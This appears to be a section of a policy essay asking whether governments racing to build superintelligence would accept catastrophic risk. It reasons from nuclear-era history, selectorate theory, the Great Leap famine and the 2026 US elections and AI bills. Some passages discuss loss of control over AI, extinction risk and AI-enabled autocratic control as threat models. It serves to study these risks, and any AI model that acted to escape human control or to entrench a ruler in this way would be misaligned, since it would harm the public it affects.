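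A government's willingness to poison a village for plutonium is poor evidence that its leaders would risk a catastrophe that would kill them too. At Mayak, the harm fell mainly on people with little power. According to a Wilson Center summary of Brown's work, many of those worst affected were working-class people or members of ethnic minorities living outside the closed cities. Beria could avoid drinking from the Techa, but he could not have escaped a superintelligence that killed everyone.

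Superintelligence could also do far more harm. The highest estimate for the Nevada tests is 212,000 cancers, most of them curable, while a 1% risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Nuclear leaders did contemplate deaths on that scale, but in their plans for war. Fallout also did its damage slowly, which gave scientists time to collect teeth and voters time to object. If people lost control of a superintelligence suddenly, there might be no such warning.

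## Were nuclear-armed leaders ready to lose whole populations?

A nuclear war would have killed far more people than making and testing the bombs did, and leaders sometimes spoke as if they could bear the losses. These statements are weak evidence that they meant it, because a leader who seems ready to lose cities is harder to threaten. War plans are better evidence, and what leaders did when war seemed close is better still.

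### Half of mankind

In November 1957 the Chinese leader Mao Zedong told a conference of communist parties in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, then called that estimate too low. According to the *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (1957), he said it "would not be that bad" if half died. He added that the other half would live under socialism and the population would recover within a century.

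Soviet leaders later cited the speech as proof that Mao would welcome a nuclear war. But in the same speech he called the prospect "very scary", and he was talking about a war imposed on China by the West. He wanted fifteen years of peace to build up Chinese industry. He also pointed out that China had no atomic bomb, only grenades. A country without the bomb has good reason to look unafraid. In *Interview with Mao* (1965), he told the American journalist Edgar Snow that calling the bomb a "paper tiger" had been a figure of speech. Still, he did count a socialist world as some compensation for more than a billion deaths.

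Mao took risks with nuclear powers, but his later caution suggests he took the prospect of a nuclear attack seriously. In 1958 his forces shelled islands that Taiwan held under American protection, but he then let the crisis fade. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards. When Moscow hinted at a nuclear strike that year, he agreed to talks and sent China's leaders out of Beijing.

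### Kahn's question

The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, with nuclear weapons if necessary, although the Soviet Union could strike back at American cities. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, asked people how many American deaths they would accept to keep that promise. He reports in *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (1960) that they usually began by insisting that no threat would make the United States break its word. After about fifteen minutes of discussion, most named a figure between 10 million and 60 million, a third of the US population, and the answers clustered towards the top of that range.

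These were conversations with unnamed Americans about a hypothetical war, so they are weak evidence of what a president would do. But they show how quickly people can come to treat tens of millions of deaths as negotiable.

Kahn thought the number of deaths would affect how each side behaved in a crisis. In a 1961 passage that Arms Control Wonk's *Its only 20 million killed* (2004) reproduces, he argues that shelters and other measures might keep American casualties to 2–20 million instead of 50–100 million. The Soviet Union would then have to act more carefully, because an American threat to fight would be easier to believe. By this reasoning, protecting people makes it easier for a government to risk their lives in a war.

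### The first American war plan

In 1960, American officers combined their separate nuclear plans into one, the Single Integrated Operational Plan. Its first version, SIOP-62, had 1,043 aiming points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. It offered 16 options, but they differed mainly in how much time the forces had to prepare.

Burr (2023) collects several official estimates of what a nuclear war would do. The last row of the table comes from Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who in 1961 drafted questions for the White House about the plan.

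| Estimate | Who would die | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 study, Soviet attack | Americans | 50 million of 179 million |
| 1958 study, American retaliation | People in the Soviet bloc and China | 196 million of 952 million |
| 1961, American forces on alert only | Soviet citizens | 80 million of 217 million |
| 1961, all American forces | Soviet citizens and Chinese | 212 million |
| 1961, according to Ellsberg | People in enemy, allied and neutral countries | About 600 million |

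The full attack would have killed 108 million Soviet citizens and 104 million Chinese, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). Ellsberg's total is much higher, partly because it includes deaths from fallout in other countries. *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (Ellsberg, 2009) says that about 100 million people would have died in mostly neutral countries next to the communist bloc, and that fallout would have wiped out Finland. His total excludes deaths from Soviet retaliation. Burr notes that researchers have not found the document Ellsberg saw, so the combined Soviet and Chinese figure of 212 million is better established.

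A Soviet invasion of West Berlin or Yugoslavia could have triggered the plan, according to The Vindicator's *Source of Pentagon Papers calls for more leaks*. The United States was therefore preparing to kill hundreds of millions of people, including many in countries outside the conflict, in response to an attack that might not have involved nuclear weapons. But the threat was meant to prevent that attack, and nobody can say whether a president would have carried it out.

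No leader had chosen the number of deaths. Planners started with targets and worked out how many weapons they needed to be confident of destroying them. The high command required at least a 75% chance of getting a weapon to each target. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) explains that planners averaged 85%, which took more weapons and added to the destruction. Presidents who saw the results often disliked them, and Nixon, Carter and Reagan all asked for less destructive options. Planners did not produce attack options that could really reduce deaths until the late 1980s.

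Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, tried to work out how much destruction would deter Soviet leaders. In 1965 he set the standard of "assured destruction" at a quarter to a third of the Soviet population (roughly 58–77 million people) and two-thirds of Soviet industry. He later lowered it to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of industry.

These numbers came from calculations of bomb damage and used no evidence about what losses Soviet leaders would accept. Pentagon analysts estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill 74 million people and destroy 76% of Soviet industry. Twice as many would kill 96 million people but destroy only 77% of industry. McNamara set his standard near the point where extra warheads added little, which also gave him a reason to refuse the generals' requests for more.

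### Would Soviet leaders have accepted 30 million deaths?

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, thought McNamara's guess was badly wrong. In July 1977 he argued in the magazine *Commentary* that the Soviet Union believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. That October, in a talk covered by Gadecki (1977) in *U.S. Defense*, he criticised the Carter administration for accepting the "theory of mutual destruction".

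1. The Soviet Union lost about 20 million people in the Second World War, roughly 12% of its population, and came out of it a great power.
2. Leaders who had lived through that war and Stalin's purges would find a similar loss bearable. By 1977, 12% of the population was about 30 million people.
3. Soviet military doctrine taught that a nuclear war could be won, and the armed forces prepared to win one.
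4. Soviet leaders might therefore accept tens of millions of deaths for a victory, and the threat of losing their cities might not deter them.

The first premise is true, and historians now put Soviet deaths in that war at 26 or 27 million. The second does not follow, because Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and surviving an invasion does not show that Soviet leaders would have chosen such losses. The experience could just as easily have made them dread another war.

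After the Cold War, John Hines, a former American defence analyst, interviewed retired Soviet officers, weapons designers and officials. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) includes General Andrian Danilevich's account of a 1972 exercise. Staff officers told the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, destroy 85% of industry and reduce the armed forces to a thousandth of their strength. They asked Brezhnev to press a button that would launch missiles with dummy warheads. He turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked the defence minister several times whether this was really just an exercise. Danilevich said the political leaders did not take part in another nuclear exercise before he left the General Staff in 1990.

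This story is evidence against Pipes's view, but it is not conclusive. Eighty million is well over twice the loss Pipes had in mind, so Brezhnev might have been terrified by that figure and still have accepted the smaller one. The account also rests on one man's memory, twenty years later. But it fits other testimony, because nobody Hines interviewed described political leaders discussing an unprovoked first strike, and several described them trying to avoid any use of nuclear weapons.

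The Second World War shaped Soviet military thinking, but not in the way Pipes described. Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, did not want to repeat the mistake of 1941 by waiting for the enemy to strike. His generals also doubted that they could retaliate. One missile specialist calculated that after a full American attack, the Soviet Union could launch only 2% of its missiles; a military institute estimated 10%. Commanders therefore wanted to strike first if they thought an American attack was coming. This was extremely dangerous, but it came from fear of being attacked, which is nearly the opposite of indifference to losses.

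The third premise is partly right. Soviet doctrine said that victory was possible, but officials had evidence against it. In 1968 a missile institute showed the defence minister calculations in which the Soviet Union could not win even by striking first. Vitalii Tsygichko, who modelled nuclear war for the General Staff, told Hines that the official belief in victory survived for ideological reasons. The military suppressed the results of the 1972 exercise to protect morale. Analysts then adjusted their models to make war look less terrible, for example by assuming that more warheads would miss or fail to explode. Danilevich said that people accepted the possibility of survival until the early 1980s.

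Some of the testimony supports Pipes. Danilevich thought that in a desperate enough situation "we would have pushed the button, especially under Khrushchev", Brezhnev's predecessor. The government stored food and built shelters, which Tsygichko took as a sign that leaders were prepared to enter a nuclear war under some circumstances. But leaders could be prepared to fight if war came without being willing to lose 30 million people for a victory.

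Former officials of a defeated state also had reason to make themselves look peaceful. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) describes nervous interviewees, incomplete answers and efforts to question people away from their colleagues. Andrew Marshall, who sponsored the study at the Pentagon, was not entirely satisfied with its findings. Even so, the interviews are better evidence of what Soviet leaders thought than the number of people who died under Stalin.

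### How each side misread the other

Most American officials did not share Pipes's view. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, thought Soviet civilian leaders did not believe they could win a nuclear war. Hines concludes that only a small, sometimes influential group of American analysts thought the Soviet Union was willing to start one. In 1976 Pipes led a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, who reviewed secret intelligence for the CIA and concluded that Soviet leaders thought a nuclear war "could be fought and won". Several members later joined the Reagan administration.

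Soviet officers made a similar mistake about the United States. Nearly all of those interviewed believed it was preparing a first strike. Satellite photographs showed American missile silos close together with little protection, so the officers reasoned that the missiles would be useful only in a first strike. The American plan did include an option to strike first, on clear warning of a Soviet attack. Soviet commanders wanted the same option for the same reason.

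Some of the evidence that most alarmed Americans had little to do with what Soviet leaders wanted. Soviet factories built more missiles than the armed forces had asked for, and when some people suggested cutting back, managers objected that workers would lose their jobs. American analysts who saw only the missiles took them as a sign of aggressive plans.

Each side also deliberately encouraged the other's fears. The Soviet Union publicly threatened to answer any nuclear strike, however small, with everything it had, while its General Staff privately considered smaller responses. Danilevich explained that the public position was meant to make Americans afraid to try a limited strike. Such a bluff can prevent an attack, but it also makes a government look more willing to sacrifice its people than it is, which in a trust dilemma makes the rival less willing to hold back.

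### Four years without a rival bomb

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, so it could have attacked the Soviet Union with almost no danger of a nuclear reply. Some Americans wanted to. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for starting a war to "compel cooperation for peace", and the Truman administration disowned him. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered privately whether the country had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. The next year his government formally rejected preventive war.

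This is evidence of restraint, though the reasons were mixed. Many officials thought a surprise attack would be wrong. But the United States also had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response. The United States might have shown less restraint if it could have disarmed the Soviet Union in a single strike. Some writers expect superintelligence to give a country that ability.

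By the early 1960s an attack would also have endangered tens of millions of Americans. In 1962 the air force asked for enough weapons to carry out a successful first strike. McNamara told President Kennedy that even after such a strike, about 100 Soviet missiles would survive and could kill roughly 50 million Americans. McNamara did not consider that an "acceptable" level of damage, and Kennedy let his decision stand.

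Not attacking had its own risks, because the Soviet arsenal kept growing. Burr cites a 1967 government study that estimated a Soviet first strike could have killed 48 million Americans in 1964 and could kill 91 million by 1968. The number of Soviet citizens that American retaliation could kill hardly changed. American leaders refused to kill millions of people to keep their lead and instead accepted a growing danger to their own population.

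### Cuba

In 1962 Khrushchev took a great risk by secretly sending nuclear missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect its communist government from an American invasion and to catch up with the United States, which had far more missiles that could reach the other side's territory. In some of the race models, the trailing side also takes great risks to catch up.

American spy planes photographed the missile sites in October. According to Nebraska Newspapers (1999), McNamara argued at the first meeting of Kennedy's advisers that the missiles made little difference to the military balance, since the Soviet Union could already hit the United States from its own territory. Kennedy also asked his advisers to consider doing nothing. His aide Ted Sorensen recalled at the JFK Library (2007) that Kennedy had said Europeans had got used to living under Soviet missiles and Americans might have to do the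 same.

Most of Kennedy's advisers first wanted to bomb the missile sites. The air force expected to destroy only about four-fifths of the missiles and said it would also have to bomb airfields and air defences. After that, the military wanted to invade. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead, to stop more weapons from arriving, against the advice of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the leaders of Congress. The blockade was the least violent military option, but it still risked nuclear war.

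Kennedy later told Sorensen that he had thought the odds of war were between one in three and even. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) also gives this as Kennedy's estimate, while the Harvard Gazette (2007) credits it to historians and adds that a war might have killed 100 million people. If both figures are right, the expected death toll was between 33 and 50 million, not far below the 80 million expected from a 1% risk of human extinction today. This toll is probably too high, because a war might have stopped before either side attacked cities. But Kennedy appears to have gone ahead despite believing there was a large risk of mass death, which makes this the clearest case in the nuclear record of a leader accepting such a gamble.

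Kennedy feared that if he did nothing, Khrushchev would push harder elsewhere, most likely in Berlin. But that fear justified a one-in-three risk of war only if leaving the missiles in place would have raised the chance of a later war by at least as much. Walton, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, thinks Kennedy went to the brink of war unnecessarily. If McNamara was right about the military balance, Kennedy ran much of this risk for his country's reputation and his own political position, rather than for a lead in weapons.

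Kennedy and Khrushchev both drew back once war seemed close. Khrushchev publicly withdrew the missiles from Cuba. Kennedy promised not to invade the island, and his brother Robert secretly told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. The journalist Michael Dobbs, interviewed in WUSF's *On The Brink* (2008), thinks the two men were practically on the same side by the end and that chance events were the greater danger.

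During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy could decide to accept a certain risk of nuclear war, but he could not keep it at that level. On October 27, 1962, Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, another strayed into Soviet airspace, and the American navy forced a Soviet submarine to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Soviet troops in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

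Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, seemed ready to lose his country's whole population. During the Cuban missile crisis, he urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba. Thirty years later, he said he had expected Cuba to be destroyed. Khrushchev rejected the idea. According to Danilevich, Castro pressed for a harder line again in the early 1980s, including possible nuclear strikes, until Soviet experts explained what the fallout would do to Cuba. Castro did not control any nuclear weapons, so these cases do not show what he would have done if the final decision had been his. They do show that a leader can persuade himself to accept such a sacrifice, and that better information about the harm can change his mind.

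### What a record without a nuclear war can show

There have been too few serious nuclear crises to show that leaders always draw back. If one counts five, none of which led to nuclear war, the record is still consistent with a risk as high as 45% per crisis, because five crises at that risk would all end without nuclear war about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). At Kennedy's lower estimate of one in three, three crises would all pass safely about 30% of the time.

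The record also suffers from survivorship bias, the error of judging a risk only from the cases that people lived through. After a nuclear war in 1962, there might have been fewer historians to study the crisis, and they would have reached a different view of Kennedy and Khrushchev. The bias is limited for nuclear war, because even Ellsberg's figure of 600 million deaths would have left about four-fifths of humanity alive. For human extinction the bias is complete, because anyone alive to look back would find that every earlier gamble had succeeded, even if each had a 50% chance of failure.

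Survivors can also shape how a crisis is remembered. The Kennedy administration hid the deal over Turkey. Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir of the crisis, admitted in 1989 that he had removed an explicit account of the deal. For years, officials and students could study the crisis as proof that a rival backs down when threatened firmly enough.

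## What stops a government from sacrificing its people

Nine days after the Cuban missile crisis ended, Kennedy's party faced congressional elections. Mao never had to face voters at all. Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed with three colleagues, implies that this difference affects how many deaths a leader will tolerate. (The Bueno de Mesquita who modelled firms racing to AGI is a different person.)

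Selectorate theory assumes that leaders want above all to stay in power. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare define the selectorate as everyone with at least a nominal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the members whose support the leader needs. In a one-party state, the coalition may be a few thousand officers and officials. In a democracy, it includes millions of people but can still be well short of a majority. *Building Blocks of Politics*, a LessWrong overview of the theory, points out that a prime minister may need only a quarter of the voters, since half the votes in half the districts are enough to win.

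Leaders can reward their supporters privately, with money and jobs, or provide things that benefit everyone, such as clean water and safety. The larger the coalition of supporters, the less each one gets from private rewards.

### The same budget with two coalitions

Suppose a country has a million people, and its leader has $50 million left to spend. Spending it on a safety programme would prevent 100 deaths, lowering each resident's risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. Each resident values that reduction at $500, which is equivalent to $5 million per death prevented. The leader could instead divide the money among the winning coalition, the people whose support keeps the leader in power.

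| | 1,000 supporters | 500,000 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for each supporter | $50,000 | $100 |
| Value of the programme to each supporter | $500 | $500 |
| Supporters among the 100 dead, on average | 0.1 | 50 |
| What the leader chooses | Cash | Safety |
| Deaths the programme must prevent to beat the cash | 10,000 | 20 |

The two leaders could be equally callous. The leader with 1,000 supporters lets 100 people die because those supporters would rather have the money. If everyone who died were outside the coalition, as most were at Mayak, that leader would not fund the programme however many lives it saved.

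A shared catastrophe is different because it kills supporters too. A 1% chance that everyone dies is a 1% risk for each supporter, and at the same rate, removing it is worth $50,000 to each of them. A 1% risk is the smallest that the leader with the small coalition would consider paying to remove, while the other leader would pay to remove one 500 times smaller. So a small coalition makes a leader much less careful about extinction, but not indifferent to it.

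Members of small coalitions also forgive a leader's failures more readily, because changing sides is much riskier for them. If all one million residents belong to the selectorate, a supporter who helps overthrow the leader has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a place in the next coalition of 1,000. If the coalition has 500,000 members, the chance is 1 in 2.

Even so, democracies may not hold back in a race. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999), in *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*, find that democratic leaders are more inclined than autocrats to put extra resources into a war once it has started, because their political survival depends on successful policy. An American president who expected voters to punish defeat in the AI race would have the same reason to push harder. Whether a large coalition restrains a leader therefore depends on what voters fear more,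 a catastrophe or losing to China.

### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China through collective farms and backyard steel furnaces. Its leaders hoped to overtake Britain within fifteen years. Like a race to superintelligence, it was a hurried attempt to gain on richer rivals, although they were not speeding up in response. According to EBSCO's *Great Leap Forward famine*, the campaign took workers away from farming, and the government sent much of the available food abroad to meet aid commitments. The famine that followed was the largest in history.

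In *Great Leap into Famine* (2011), the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda reports that specialist demographers' estimates of the famine's death toll range from 18 million to 32.5 million. ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* adds two higher estimates, 35 million by the journalist Yang Jisheng and 45 million by the historian Frank Dikötter. James C. Scott, writing in the London Review of Books, considers Dikötter's figure high but "not preposterous".

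Much of the disagreement is about how many people would have died anyway. Dikötter assumes a normal death rate of 10 per 1,000 a year, which Ó Gráda finds implausibly low for a country where the rate had been about 25 within the previous decade. China had roughly 650 million people, so assuming a normal rate of 15 instead would lower the count of famine deaths over three years by almost 10 million.

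Villagers died at much higher rates than people in towns. In Anhui, the province that lost the largest share of its population, the death rate rose to about 3.6 times its earlier level in towns and almost eight times in the countryside. This fits selectorate theory, because the party depended more on officials and industrial workers than on peasants. But poverty and bad harvests also mattered. Ó Gráda finds that regional income and harvest size explain about half the variation in excess deaths, although bad policy caused some of the harvest failures.

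False reports made the famine worse. Local officials competed to announce record harvests, and the state used their figures to decide how much grain to take from the villages. On paper, the 1958 harvest came to 200 million tonnes, enough to give everyone about 2,170 calories a day. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward at a party meeting in July 1959, Mao removed him, and other officials learned to keep quiet.

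In October 1960 Mao was visibly shaken by reports of mass starvation in Xinyang, in Henan province. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, grasped the scale of the disaster only when he visited his home village in 1961. Both men then supported changes that helped end the famine. Ó Gráda concludes that the leaders were guilty of "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance" rather than of deliberately starving millions. They had largely not examined the risk of famine, and they had made it hard to examine by punishing people who brought bad news. But some of the killing was deliberate. As ChinaFile notes, local officials beat people to death on suspicion of hoarding grain.

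The leader in the budget example knows exactly how many people will die, but Mao did not, partly because the officials he relied on hid the deaths to protect their positions. A government racing to superintelligence could have the same problem if the only people who understood the danger were engineers and officials whose careers depended on finishing first.

### What a free press does and does not prevent

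The Indian economist Amartya Sen argued that no country with regular elections and a free press has ever had a major famine. Newspapers show the government where people are starving, and opposition parties hold it accountable if it does nothing. India had repeated famines under British rule, the last of them in Bengal in 1943, but none on that scale after independence. Critics point to Malawi, where people starved in 2002 under an elected government, though in far smaller numbers.

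Sen also saw that this protection was limited. He and the economist Jean Drèze compared death rates in India and China in the 1980s and found that about 3.9 million more Indians died each year than would have died at China's rate. That was about 31 million people over eight years, close to demographers' higher estimates of deaths in the whole Chinese famine. India's newspapers and voters prevented sudden mass starvation but tolerated chronic hunger and disease, which killed people a few at a time and rarely made the front page.

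China's record since Mao also includes evidence against a simple reading of selectorate theory. By the time China dropped its strict Covid controls in December 2022, it had reported about 5,000 deaths, while the United States had lost more than a million people. The party had staked its reputation on stopping the virus, which could also infect officials and their families. A government with a small coalition can be very protective of its people when a danger also threatens members of the coalition.

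### Whose deaths voters mind

Most research on how voters react to deaths is about soldiers. The political scientist John Mueller studied American opinion during the Korean and Vietnam wars and found that support fell by about 15 percentage points each time the number of American casualties grew tenfold. By that rule, support falls as much when casualties rise from 1,000 to 10,000 as when they rise from 10,000 to 100,000, so each early casualty reduces support more than a later one does.

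Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argued from surveys during the Iraq war that casualties reduce support for a war less than Mueller's rule suggests if people expect to win. Americans who thought the war was right and would succeed would accept many more deaths. In an AI race, a president would therefore have a reason to tell voters that victory was close. Casualties in these wars built up over months and years, but a gamble on superintelligence would cause none until it failed.

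Voters are much less protective of foreigners. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran in which the president could use a nuclear weapon on civilians instead of continuing an invasion. Stanford News (2017) quotes Sagan as saying that 60% would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to prevent an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers, or 100 civilians for each soldier. Approval was about as high when the strike would kill 100,000 civilians rather than 2 million.

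People can approve of a massacre more easily in a questionnaire than in a real war, when they would see photographs of the victims. Even so, according to CISAC's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*, Sagan and Valentino conclude that public opinion is unlikely to seriously constrain a president considering nuclear weapons in wartime. Officials were responsible for much of the restraint when American governments rejected preventive war in the early nuclear age. Voters might do a good deal to stop a government from endangering them, but they can't be relied on to protect a rival's citizens.

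### If the state no longer needs its people

Governments that don't hold fair elections still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them some reason to keep people alive and reasonably content. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. If AI does the work and robots protect the rulers, both reasons weaken.

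Their main evidence comes from countries that live off oil. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had been in power since the 1970s. In Oman, 159 of every 1,000 children died young in 1971, but 9 did by 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 per 1,000 to 109, still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa. So a ruler who does not need to tax people may neglect them, but will not necessarily do so.

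Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, two political scientists whom Drago and Laine quote, explain the difference mainly by the threat of revolt, which gave Oman's sultan good reason to buy his people's loyalty. Drago and Laine reply that AI could remove this protection too, since a state with automated surveillance and cheap armed drones could easily detect and crush a revolt.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) emphasises that governments depend on people to carry out their orders. Police officers and soldiers can refuse, and a government that harms their communities may lose their loyalty. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament during an attempted coup. Automated forces would have no ties to those communities. Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition between states to speed up automation, because a country that keeps people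 in jobs that AI does better may fall behind. A race would therefore weaken some of the restraints on the governments taking part in it.

In selectorate theory, all this amounts to a smaller winning coalition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that even dictators now need supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and that AI loyal to the dictator could do both jobs. If the leader in the budget example could rule with only ten supporters, each would get $5 million in cash. At the same rate, even a programme that saved them from certain death would be worth no more to them than the money. Nobody values their own life like that, but the example shows how little other people's safety would have to cost before such a leader paid for it.

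### Why the restraints might last

Property, laws, elections and armies would still exist on the day machines could do everyone's job. People would still own shares and land, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that they would receive the income from AI even if nobody earned a wage. A government could also tax that income heavily and share it out. The changes would be gradual, so people would have time to see what was going wrong and respond. The post concedes that ownership could become concentrated in very few hands. This matters because a government answerable only to a few owners would have a very small coalition.

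Norway shows that institutions can outlast the incentives that helped create them. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, yet its citizens share in the wealth because it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found the oil. Drago and Laine accept this example but doubt that many countries could copy it. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, a group of mostly rich democracies. If that share approached the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, the state would need ordinary taxpayers much less.

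People may also resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual-disempowerment scenarios for assuming that societies slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict to begin before the technology arrives, because people react to what they think is coming. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI would make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because autonomous systems might disobey and more citizens would be redundant and disaffected.

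The strongest reason to doubt that AI will free leaders from these restraints during the race is that a government has to decide whether to gamble on superintelligence before it has one, while it still depends on human taxpayers, soldiers and engineers. If the AI company employees who signed the July letter on pacing stopped work together, they could delay the race considerably, though their leverage will shrink as AI takes over more of the research. The end of this dependence is therefore more likely to affect the last steps of a race, and what the winner does afterwards, than the decision to enter it.

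### What American voters did in November 2026

On November 3, 2026, American voters had an unusually direct chance to obstruct the AI industry when ten states held 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided with limits in 40 of them, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota.

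The results included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. In Boulder City, Nevada, and Wilmington, Ohio, voters refused to open land where companies could have built. Nine of the 40 votes were non-binding. The places that voted were also not typical, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where people have already organised around a particular project.

Few of these voters seem to have been thinking about superintelligence. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists their concerns as electricity costs, local control and the industry's rapid expansion. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises utility bills and pollution. A local ban deals with such problems well, since the noise and fumes go elsewhere. But it does almost nothing about loss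 of control over AI, because the company can build in another county and the danger to the town stays the same.

A rising electricity bill is also much easier to believe in than a risk of extinction. Suppose a data centre adds $20 a month, or $240 a year, to a household's bill. At the $5 million per life used earlier, a voter who puts the risk of extinction at 1% would value removing it at $50,000, about 200 times the yearly increase in the bill. But a voter who puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 would pay only $50 to remove it and should care more about the bill. Experts disagree so widely that each voter can find a scientist who shares their view. Polls suggest that most Americans are worried about extinction, but a president will feel little pressure if that worry doesn't change anyone's vote.

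The congressional elections on the same day fit this pattern. Democrats won both houses by wide margins and take control in January 2027. They also made large gains in the states, where Bonatesta expects them to control most legislative chambers for the first time since before the 2010 elections. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. The news site Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly and groups that favoured safety did well, so politicians may now be less afraid of the industry.

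Voters helped limit nuclear fallout even though they could not see it, but evidence of AI's dangers as persuasive as the fallout found in children's teeth might come only after an accident. Anger about the visible harms of data centers could slow the race as a side effect, if local bans made computing power scarce. But that anger could fade if companies paid for their own electricity and built in the desert, and the danger of losing control of AI would remain.

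Voters may also become less willing to support restraints on AI as they use it more. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that people may come to depend on it at work and at home, which would make the immediate drawbacks of restraint more obvious than the benefits. Job losses and misuse could instead increase support for restraint. The paper recommends that governments restrain the development of new systems but let people keep using existing ones, so that voters would not have to give up tools they rely on.

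By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, which Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. That requirement alone would not stop a company from using a model internally to build the next one, and much of a race to superintelligence would happen through such internal use.

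The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. That last power comes closest to restraining a race, though a president who wanted to win could decline to use it.

Any of the three bills would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. Gan's racing laboratories take the same 18 months to go from automated engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists.

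## Would states fight, sabotage or bargain to stop a rival's lead?

A government that wins over its voters still has to consider how its rival will react. If laboratories in the United States or China seemed close to superintelligence, the other country might attack them, secretly sabotage them or offer a deal. An attack could kill many people even if nobody ever built superintelligence, but the fear of one might persuade a government to stop trying to build it.

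### Why a promise might not be enough

States sometimes attack a rival whose power is growing because the rival cannot credibly promise not to use that power later. Fearon set out the logic of this commitment problem in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear state.

Suppose two states dispute influence that is worth 100 to each. Today each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each side 20. Fighting is therefore worth 30 to each (50 − 20), and both would do better to split the influence evenly and get 50. But one of them will soon have superintelligence, and could then win a war 95% of the time. Fighting would then be worth −15 to the weaker state (5 − 20), so it would have to accept almost any terms. The weaker state may therefore do better to attack now, which is worth 30 to it, than to wait and possibly get nothing.

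A war today would leave each state with 30, so both would prefer a permanent split that gave the stronger state 60 and its rival 40. The stronger state would promise that split, but once it has superintelligence, nothing will stop it from taking the 40 back. So the rival attacks now, and they end up with 30 each.

If each side would lose more than 50 in a war today, the weaker state would rather wait, even if it expected to get nothing later. Nuclear weapons can raise the losses far above that. The two states could also agree not to build superintelligence. That agreement is easier to trust than a promise about how to use the technology, because if one side breaks the agreement, the other may still be strong enough to respond.

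Fear of a rising rival has led people to consider extreme measures before. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. An American envoy raised the programme with Khrushchev in 1963, but Khrushchev was not interested in joint action. The United States did not attack, even though it had a huge military advantage and China had no nuclear weapons yet. China tested its first bomb the next year.

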